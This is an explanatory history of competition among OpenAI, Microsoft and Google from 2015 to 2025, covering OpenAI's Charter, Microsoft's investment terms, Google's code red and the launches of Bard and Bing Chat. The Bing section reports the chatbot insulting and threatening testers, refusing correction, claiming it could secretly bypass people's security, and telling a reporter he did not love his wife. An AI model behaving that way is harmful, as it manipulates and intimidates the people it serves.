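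Musk correctly predicted that the work would come to cost billions of dollars a year, but OpenAI did not need that much immediately. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. That July it took $1 billion from Microsoft. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contrasted the deal with OpenAI's founding purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years after Musk's email.

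### The promise to stop competing

The founders knew that their laboratory might contribute to a race. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to build AGI. OpenAI made this a public commitment in its Charter, a short statement of principles first published that April (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's Charter names the worry directly: late in the development of AGI, competition could leave no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI therefore commits to stop competing with another project and start assisting it, on these conditions:

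- The other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".
- It comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

OpenAI would work out the details case by case. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

No public record shows that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. It would be hard to trigger because the Charter appoints no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, how close that rival is, and whether OpenAI is behind. Musk's 2016 forecast for DeepMind would not have met the example threshold, and given what the founders said about Hassabis, they might not have counted DeepMind as value-aligned. A careless rival is the more frightening case, and the clause does not require OpenAI to stop competing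 with one. The Charter also states that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge because advocating for safety would not be enough, and the clause never applies as long as OpenAI succeeds in staying there.

OpenAI kept the Charter through its 2025 restructuring and still had it on its website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, does not repeat the pledge. In it, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the Charter's clause because it could include rivals that are behind OpenAI, but it commits OpenAI to much less.

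### A counterweight or the start of a race

Admirers and critics of OpenAI's founding can cite the same emails. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by opponents of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Altman's first message to Musk and presents the founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. On this reading, Google was so far ahead that somebody had to counter it. Others think the founders started the race they feared by creating a rival to the only serious AGI project at the time.

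The case for a counterweight to Google depends first on whether Google was unopposed. Its large rivals also had AI laboratories, but none had made AGI its main goal, and Google had far more compute than OpenAI's founders could buy. The founders' fear of a single dominant company was reasonable, even if Musk exaggerated how close DeepMind was to AGI.

OpenAI's later history undercuts the claim that it would be a safer kind of organization than Google. The laboratory was meant to keep AGI out of corporate hands, but within four years it depended on a large corporation. It also changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). This doesn't prove that the founders were insincere in 2015, and OpenAI may still have balanced Google, because two profit-seeking companies can keep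 each other from dominating.

Apart from the reported counter-offers, there is little sign that Google sped up because of OpenAI between 2015 and 2018, which critics would need to show to blame the founding for the race. Google had bought DeepMind and begun designing its own AI chips before OpenAI existed. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, which was partly safety research. Google's well-documented alarm came only after ChatGPT was released.

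The critics' objection to the argument itself is stronger, because anyone who distrusts the current leaders can reuse it. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 with a stronger emphasis on safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after attacking OpenAI's conduct. Each group of founders could believe that it was safer to take the lead themselves than to leave it to others. The argument gave people who were worried about AI a reason to build it, though it cannot explain every entrant, because money and ambition also attracted founders.

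The view that OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google fits the founders' stated purpose fairly well. The critics are probably right about the eventual effect, though nobody knows how long Google would have remained the only large company with a serious AGI project if Altman had not written to Musk.

### Whether OpenAI and Google were racing by 2018

From the start, OpenAI set its announced funding, salaries and hardware plans in reaction to Google. The published emails don't show Google reacting to OpenAI in a comparable way, so any race at this stage was mostly OpenAI responding to Google. OpenAI also bought computing from the companies it hoped to outdo. It had a deal with Amazon for $50 million of computing at a price of $10 million, according to an internal Microsoft presentation that GeekWire describes. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was arranging to move OpenAI's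 computing from Google to Microsoft.

OpenAI's founders thought the first AGI might give its owner control over everyone else, so they expected an enormous reward for being first. They could not test this belief because no one had built AGI. The rewards they could observe were small and brief. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year.

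The main thing OpenAI lost in competing with Google was its original non-profit structure. In a draft of its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI admitted that its founders had feared a for-profit company would mean giving up their mission. They created one anyway because they could not raise enough money as a non-profit. Rivalry was only part of the reason, because building AGI would have needed a great deal of compute even if Google had not been trying to build it too. There is little evidence from these years that OpenAI cut safety work to keep up.

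Google could probably have slowed down without losing its position. Musk thought OpenAI had no chance of catching it without a dramatic change. OpenAI could also have slowed down commercially, since it had hardly any customers to lose and, by Altman's estimate in December 2018, enough money for about two years. But slowing down would have meant giving up its chance of reaching AGI before Google, which was why Altman had proposed OpenAI.

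## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

OpenAI got most of the compute it needed to compete with Google from Microsoft, which had no part in its founding. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the new laboratory from its public announcement in December 2015. He noticed Amazon's cloud business among the donors and asked his staff in a message, "Did we get called to participate?" GeekWire found the message among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents, which may therefore overrepresent the moments when Microsoft's executives doubted OpenAI or its motives.

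### The requests of 2017 and 2018

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was behind Amazon's, and having a famous AI laboratory as a customer would be good advertising. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. According to GeekWire, Microsoft also wanted OpenAI to promote Azure, but Musk hated that condition and Microsoft soon dropped it. OpenAI moved from Amazon to Azure that November.

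In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat a professional player at Dota 2, and Nadella wrote to congratulate Altman. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, Altman proposed working together on the next stage, matches between teams of five. He estimated that the computing would cost about $300 million at Azure's list prices and admitted that OpenAI could not pay for much of it.

Jason Zander, who ran Azure, asked around Microsoft and found little enthusiasm for a deal with OpenAI. According to 24sata's *Otkriveni mailovi iz 2018*, a Croatian report on the emails, Microsoft's AI team saw no value in working with OpenAI, and its researchers thought their own work was more advanced. The public relations staff disliked the theme of machines beating people. Zander told Nadella that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in extra revenue to make sense (Windows Central, *Microsoft feared that OpenAI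 might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*). A later internal analysis projected a loss of about $150 million over several years. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

Altman tried again in January 2018 with a smaller request, proposing that OpenAI license its game-playing technology to Microsoft's Xbox division in return for $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits. Xbox could not afford it. Nadella forwarded the proposal to about 15 executives and wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. But he thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams were.

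Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was also very sceptical that one was near. He complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning graphics chips that any supplier could provide. He worried about the publicity if Microsoft said no, because OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon" and disparage Azure as it left. He was not sure that OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price.

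The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* links Microsoft's worry about Amazon to its later investment. The timeline only weakly supports this link, because Microsoft's executives were worried about Amazon in January 2018 and still did not pay. By then, OpenAI had already gone to Google for its largest project. Something else must have changed the executives' minds by the summer of 2019.

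### Six months to copy a Google model

In October 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words in text. Its larger version, BERT-large, had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Google had described the design openly, so Microsoft's engineers knew what to build. They still took about six months to train a copy because their computing systems were not good enough.

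Scott explained why this alarmed him in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019 (Nadella and Scott 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which includes Nadella's reply). Google had finished BERT at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models before Microsoft could train a model of BERT's size. Scott could already see the effect. Google Search had jumped by 10 percentage points on one measure of how well it answered questions, and Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

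Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that same day, calling it a very good explanation of why he wanted to do the OpenAI deal. This is very direct evidence that Microsoft was reacting to a rival, because an executive named Google in the email and Nadella, who made the decision, gave that as his reason.

Scott argued that investing in OpenAI would help Microsoft improve its poor training systems. In a confidential memo to Microsoft's board, described by GeekWire, he said Azure needed a "frontier AI workload". A cloud company learns what to build from customers who push its machines to the limit. Google had such users among its own researchers, but Microsoft did not. OpenAI would be that customer, and Microsoft could then sell the improved systems to others and use OpenAI's models in its own products. Scott wrote that building a comparable programme alone would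 be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked the people and the experience.

Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. OpenAI had earlier looked like a lab for building AI that plays video games, but Nadella testified that he and Scott chose it because its work on large language models looked more promising than the alternatives.

The email became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google, according to *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024). Google's lawyers probably introduced it, since its exhibit number starts with DX, which usually marks a defendant's exhibit. It suited them to show that Microsoft had fallen behind through its own weakness. Scott also had a motive to sound worried, since he was arguing for a billion-dollar deal. But the six months spent on BERT-large is a more credible detail,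 because it is specific and would have been embarrassing for a chief technology officer to report to Bill Gates.

### Three investments and their terms

Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI in three steps:

| Date | Amount | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for another | Exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing; commercial licence to its technology; approval rights over major decisions |
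| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Kept private until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Brought the total to about $13 billion |

Microsoft paid the money out gradually. It had paid $11.6 billion by September 2025, according to a company filing cited in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports put the share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. For years, Microsoft paid OpenAI part of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

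Hood told Nadella that OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining". She expected most of Microsoft's money to come from Azure anyway.

Under an unusual term of the deal, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's later models if OpenAI's board declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the non-profit's control, and it gave the two companies opposite interests in how to define AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

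Microsoft probably did not expect to win a race to AGI, since in 2019 it accepted a clause that would end its access once AGI was reached. Its executives probably agreed to this because they thought AGI was far off, as Scott and Shum had written a year earlier. They wanted better language models and a demanding customer for Azure.

### How cloud credits come back as revenue

An investor that also sells computing can recover much of what it invests. Suppose Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends all of it on Azure. Microsoft records the $1 billion as revenue. If the electricity, staff and wear on the servers cost Microsoft $600 million, then it has in effect paid $600 million for a stake that would have cost another investor the full $1 billion.

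The news site Semafor reported in November 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI from that January took the form of credits, which let OpenAI use a certain amount of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, without paying. Credits tie OpenAI more closely to Microsoft than cash would, because Microsoft keeps the cash and OpenAI cannot spend the credits at Amazon.

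Cloud credits cost Microsoft little only while it has spare servers. When servers are scarce, every hour of server time that OpenAI uses is one that Microsoft cannot sell to another customer or give to its own researchers. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he called the investment a "one-way door" because it diverted scarce computing from Microsoft's own AI teams.

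The arrangement also makes sales figures harder to interpret, because a cloud company that funds its own customer appears to have more independent demand than it does. This was a fair complaint about the early years. Michael Wetter, who handles such deals for Microsoft, testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion of direct revenue by March 2025, less than Microsoft had invested.

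Microsoft's investment explains much less of its recent revenue from OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI, about twice the $11.9 billion it had paid into the company since 2019. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, gives both figures from Microsoft's annual report. Most of the $24.1 billion must have come from OpenAI's customers and its other investors. But OpenAI was still losing money heavily, so some of Azure's growth depended on investors being willing to cover those losses.

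### The fear of becoming IBM

In April 2022, while Microsoft's executives were preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella warned in an internal email that OpenAI could become the next Microsoft and leave Microsoft in IBM's position, GeekWire reports. IBM launched its first personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the software to other manufacturers. Those manufacturers copied IBM's machine, and Microsoft ended up earning far more from personal computers than IBM did.

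Nadella's comparison implies that a company can enter a market early, sell a successful product, and still lose most of the profit to a supplier. In a July email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he told Hood and two colleagues that Microsoft was "a very thin layer" on top of the chipmaker Nvidia, while OpenAI held all the valuable technology. He wrote that the business would lose $4 billion the next year, and that he had seen nothing like it in 30 years in the industry. He argued that Microsoft would be better off as just an investor if it was going to spend that much without controlling its own future. He wanted to spend the money, provided Microsoft developed its own chips and a team able to build models without OpenAI.

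Before ChatGPT, some of the pressure on OpenAI to sell products came from Microsoft, its main backer, rather than from a competitor. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before the next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales staff in response.

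In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the return within four years. Musk's lawyers used the memo to show how much Microsoft stood to gain from a charity. Nadella answered that the investment could just as easily have returned nothing, and that it worked out well "because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

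The projected return was about seven times the investment. Leaving aside interest and the cost of the data centres, Microsoft would break even on average if it had a one in seven chance of receiving the full $92 billion. An investor who did not care about beating Google might have made the same investment. But including the data centres changes the calculation considerably. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026. If OpenAI stops paying, Microsoft can rent much of the data centre equipment to other customers, but probably not all of it at the same price.

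### Influence without a board seat

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Murati warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on its board.

Microsoft still had plenty of influence. Within about a day, its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, mostly to replace the shares they would lose. Nadella testified that he did not want this, but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to leave for Microsoft's competitors. Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Before then, he discussed possible board members with Nadella and Scott. Nadella objected to a former head of Google's cloud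 business, and to a former Amazon board member whom Scott had suggested.

The episode drew the attention of competition authorities, which have to decide whether a large shareholder controls a company. None of those in Europe blocked the partnership:

- Germany's Federal Cartel Office had just decided, in November 2023, that it could not review the deal as a merger because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft invested.
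- The European Commission concluded by June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control. It went on to ask both companies whether their exclusive terms harmed competitors.
- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took until March 2025. It found that Microsoft had acquired "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control, so it had no merger to investigate.

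The US Federal Trade Commission included the partnership in a wider study of such deals. In July 2024, Microsoft gave up the non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board that it had taken after the crisis.

These decisions depended on the legal meaning of control and did not establish that the partnership was good for competition. Microsoft's contracts gave it a kind of power that merger law handles poorly. Under the 2019 agreement, major changes to OpenAI's for-profit arm needed approval from investors who had contributed most of its capital. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it at first and 98% at one later point, so it effectively had a veto. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never refused a request, but OpenAI may not have asked for things it expected Microsoft to refuse.

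If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, the two would have counted as one competitor, and a good part of the "race" of those years would have been cooperation within a single group.

### The partners become competitors

Microsoft began to build the independence that Nadella had asked for in 2022. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, along with most of the staff of his start-up Inflection, to run its consumer AI products. That summer it listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. Suleyman's group released its first large language model under the MAI name in August 2025. In the spring of 2026 Microsoft told investors that MAI models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that a transcription model used chips 67% more efficiently. These models were useful for cutting costs, but they do narrower tasks than the frontier models that OpenAI sells. Microsoft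 has also taken a stake in Anthropic.

OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft would supply and more customers than it could reach through Azure. The companies have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute and kept only a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer.

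The largest change came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on the conversion, and Microsoft could veto it, which gave Microsoft a strong position in the negotiations. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI as it stood at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would justify a larger share for Microsoft's early investment. The two companies agreed on a 32.5% share for Microsoft, which new investment had reduced to about 27% by the time the deal closed. The reduced share was worth roughly $135 billion, according to Microsoft (2025).

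OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier terms had restricted. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services.

OpenAI could now buy compute from anyone, but Azure was still the only outside cloud that could offer developers access to OpenAI's models, and this became the next dispute. According to the Vietnamese site index.vn, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its Amazon contract in February 2026, and Amazon promised to put as much as $50 billion into the company. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over the deal. In an internal memo that April, OpenAI executive Denise Dresser complained that the partnership with Microsoft limited how many business customers OpenAI could reach.

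The companies avoided a lawsuit by amending the contract again on 27 April 2026. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had contracts with Amazon and Google's cloud business. The amendment gave it permission to offer all its products on both companies' clouds. Amazon announced the next day that it would sell OpenAI's models.

| Term | Before 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
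|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI buys compute | Azure | Any cloud | Any cloud |
| Where developers buy access to its models | OpenAI or Azure | OpenAI or Azure | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Excludes models made after AGI | To 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | No effect on licence or payments |
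| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues | Until the panel confirms AGI | To 2030, up to a fixed total |

Microsoft (2026) did not publish the limit on the revenue share, which The Information put at $38 billion. The same amendment ended the payments Microsoft made to OpenAI from its own sales.

Microsoft owned 25% of OpenAI in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not explain the fall, but its percentage would shrink without any sale if OpenAI issued new shares to others. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI reached in late 2026, 24% would be worth about $300 billion.

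The two companies still depend heavily on each other. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface computers (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion. An analysis reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) suggests that Microsoft's AI sales would be much smaller without OpenAI.

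### Rivalry and ordinary investment

The partnership is better evidence that companies react to rivals than the founding of OpenAI is, because a large company's private records cite Google as the reason for a specific decision. The same records show the limits of that reaction. Although Microsoft's executives worried about Amazon, they refused OpenAI $300 million in 2017, and even $35 million the next January, because nobody could tell them what Microsoft would get for the money. In 2019 Google made the matter urgent, but Microsoft still wanted a return, and the executives could now name the benefits: better computing systems, a licence to use language models, and Azure sales.

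Microsoft's executives did not expect much of the return on the investment to come from being first to AGI. In his email, Scott described the damage from being late as a weaker search engine and worse email software. Nadella's comparison with IBM was about which company would own the valuable part of the product. By October 2025 Microsoft was insisting on rights to models made after AGI. Its executives may have come to take the possibility of AGI more seriously, though any careful lawyer would also have wanted to remove the clause excluding those models.

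The cost test gives a mixed result. The expected loss of $4 billion was more than Nadella had seen in 30 years, and Microsoft's own researchers went short of compute, but the company also expected to make many times its money. The documents don't show that Microsoft accepted a danger to the public in order to keep up, though they are about money and control and would rarely mention safety anyway.

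Microsoft was also able to turn OpenAI down, wait more than a year, and still become its main investor. OpenAI has less freedom now than it had then, because it has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure and well over $100 billion with Amazon. It can pay only if its sales keep growing or investors keep covering its losses. If OpenAI alone decided to slow down, it would still owe its suppliers for the computers, and Microsoft could lose a customer that provides a ninth of its revenue.

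## ChatGPT and the emergency responses at Google and OpenAI, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, a kind of language model that OpenAI had been selling to software developers since 2020, but now anyone could talk to the model on a web page. Altman announced a million users within five days, and by January 2023 there were 100 million, according to *Microsoft and Google are in a ‘Game of Thrones’ battle over A.I* (Bove, 2023).

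OpenAI was already hurrying before ChatGPT alarmed anyone at Google. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to wait for its next model, GPT-4, until some executives began to worry that a rival would release a chatbot first. In mid-November 2022 they told staff to build one from the older model, and it was online about two weeks later. Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, earlier in 2022 but held it back, and later said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI.

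### The chatbot Google already had

Google had unveiled LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in 2021. It could converse on almost any subject, and in the summer of 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient. From that August, outsiders could try it, but only through an app with a few narrow exercises. ChatGPT depended on Google's transformer design, but Google lacked a product of its own.

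At a company-wide meeting in mid-December, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information than a small start-up did, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Language models can write plausible but false sentences, and people expect correct answers from Google. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports a similar explanation from Pichai, who said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, but that in 2022 it still had too many faults for people to accept it from Google.

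Google also had a financial reason to wait. It earns money when people click on advertisements beside the search results, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on anything. Search brought in $149 billion in 2021, more than half of the company's revenue, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT could disrupt the business of search* (2022). Amr Awadallah, who had worked at Google and now ran a start-up with similar technology, told Grant and Metz of the New York Times that this was a "business model issue".

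Google's search business and its reputation both gave it reason to wait, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. OpenAI had no search business to damage and much less of a reputation to lose. As late as 5 December, Fortune (2022) argued that Alphabet had little to gain by rushing out unfinished projects that might damage trust in the company or reduce its revenue.

### From the code red to Bard

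Google's management declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported on 21 December 2022 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products until its annual conference in May. One executive said Google's future depended on the effort.

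This is stronger evidence that Google was reacting to a rival than anything from OpenAI's early years, because Google changed its plans within weeks and its own records link the change to a rival. The reassignments may also have weakened safety work, since Trust and Safety staff normally check products for harm. But Grant and Metz do not say which checks the staff gave up, if any, and OpenAI's shortened safety tests in 2024 are clearer evidence of that effect.

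In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to advise on its AI strategy (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). Google was also testing a search page that could answer questions directly, according to internal documents seen by CNBC. On a call on 2 February, Pichai promised investors that the public would be able to use Google's newest AI "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). That same week, Google announced a cloud partnership with Anthropic, in which it had recently invested.

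The next three days went badly for Google.

On Monday, 6 February, Pichai announced Bard, a Google chatbot based on a small version of LaMDA that needed much less compute. Google opened it first to "trusted testers" and planned to release it to the public within weeks. Pichai's post, *An important next step on our AI journey*, suggested asking Bard to explain discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old.

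On Tuesday, 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. "A race starts today", Nadella told the audience, according to Michigan Public (2023). Google may have chosen Monday for its announcement to get ahead of Microsoft, though it also had an event in Paris that Wednesday.

On Wednesday, 8 February 2023, people noticed that Bard had made a mistake in Google's own advertisement. It credited the Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken such pictures in 2004, as WRVO (2023), an American public radio station, pointed out. Google's Paris event impressed few people. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during the day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot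 Bard flubs answer in ad*.

Investors seem to have taken $100 billion off Alphabet's value because they saw the astronomy mistake as a sign that Google was unprepared and might lose part of its search business to Microsoft. If so, they were wrong. Google kept its dominance in search, and in September 2025 Alphabet's value passed $3 trillion, more than twice what it had been that Wednesday. The $100 billion loss shows why Google's executives were under pressure, since shareholders would punish them for looking slow as well as for making mistakes.

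Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Google had spent years developing the underlying model, so the code red mainly made the company more willing to release it.

### Microsoft's new Bing

Microsoft had much less to lose than Google. Bing had a small share of searches, and even a slight gain would bring in billions of dollars from advertising, while Google could hardly gain share and risked earning less from every search. Nadella said he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance." In an interview carried by the South African site TechCentral, he compared the opportunity to the one Google had used to overtake AltaVista, an older company that ran a leading search engine in the 1990s.

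At the launch, Microsoft said it and OpenAI had been "intentional" about safeguards against harmful content (IT-Online). Within days, testers published conversations in which the chatbot argued, insulted them or made threats. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for an earlier version. *Bing Unbound*, a collection of such exchanges, includes one in which the chatbot claimed it could bypass people's security and privacy without their knowledge. In another, it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he did not love his wife.

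Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 a day. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. Such a chatbot produces each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, so after one hostile reply the next is likely to be hostile too. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier text. Microsoft found that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more, so the limit had little effect on most users. It soon raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, and by March to ten and 120, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

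Microsoft had some warning of its chatbot's rudeness on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a new chat feature in Bing. Willison (2023) drew attention to the thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noting the same arguing and refusal to accept correction. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the chatbot had also told the user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft then confirmed to Al-Sibai, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, that it had begun testing Sydney, which used earlier models, more than a year before. According to The Star (2023), Microsoft had spent months tuning the chatbot to try to stop its aggressive replies.

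Microsoft had been working on a chatbot for Bing since long before ChatGPT came out, so a rush to answer ChatGPT does not fully explain the episode. Microsoft knew that the earlier chatbot could turn hostile, but the launch version used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and Microsoft may have believed that the better model had solved the problem. It could still have capped conversations from the first day, and a company less eager to surprise Google might have tested long conversations more carefully. No public document shows that Nadella or his executives weighed the risk of hostile replies and accepted it to beat Google. The harm was small, partly because Microsoft had given only a limited number of people access.

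Bing reached 100 million daily users in March 2023, but its share of searches barely moved. By the end of the year Nadella was calling his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

### Google combines its two laboratories

Google still had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which competed with each other for staff, credit and compute. On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis and made Jeff Dean chief scientist for the whole company. Pichai and Hassabis said the merger would speed up progress. The laboratories' main joint project was Gemini, a new family of models.

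ChatGPT was probably the decisive reason for the merger's timing. Google had put up with the duplication for nine years and ended it less than five months after ChatGPT's release. There was a good case for merging even without a rival, because training the largest models had become so expensive that running two programmes made little sense. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, describes a harder problem that a merger could not solve, which was how to compete in chatbots without ruining the business that paid for them.

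Google's first products after the merger had embarrassing errors. It released Gemini in December 2023, and within months it had to apologize for the model's historically inaccurate pictures of people. In 2024, some of its new AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. Dean had warned of this kind of embarrassment, and Google now accepted it. Yet few people stopped using Google, so the reputational risk that had held LaMDA back was smaller than Google's executives had feared.

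### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on most published tests. Altman had already warned staff of "rough vibes" and temporary economic headwinds from Google's recovery. On 1 December he declared a code red of his own and wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to a report by The Information that Goldman cites.

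Altman moved employees to ChatGPT to improve it for everyday use. To free them, OpenAI delayed advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant, according to an article by the financial magazine Barron's in Mint. OpenAI badly needed the advertising income, since it had promised to spend more than $1 trillion, mostly on computing, and expected about $20 billion in annualized revenue that year. But Altman thought losing users would cost more than delaying the ads.

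He also promised a new model for the following week, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and four weeks after GPT-5.1. OpenAI could not have trained such a model in ten days. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, told reporters that the work had taken many months and that the code red was not why the model came out that week. She had an obvious reason to deny that a rival had set the date, but the emergency could have moved the release by a few weeks at most. Its effect on the delayed projects is much clearer.

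Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines more than 50 tests into one score, gives a rough idea of the result. GPT-5.1 scores 149.8, Gemini 3 Pro 153.4 and GPT-5.2 153.8. The last two scores differ by much less than the margin of error, so OpenAI had caught up with Google but had not clearly passed it.

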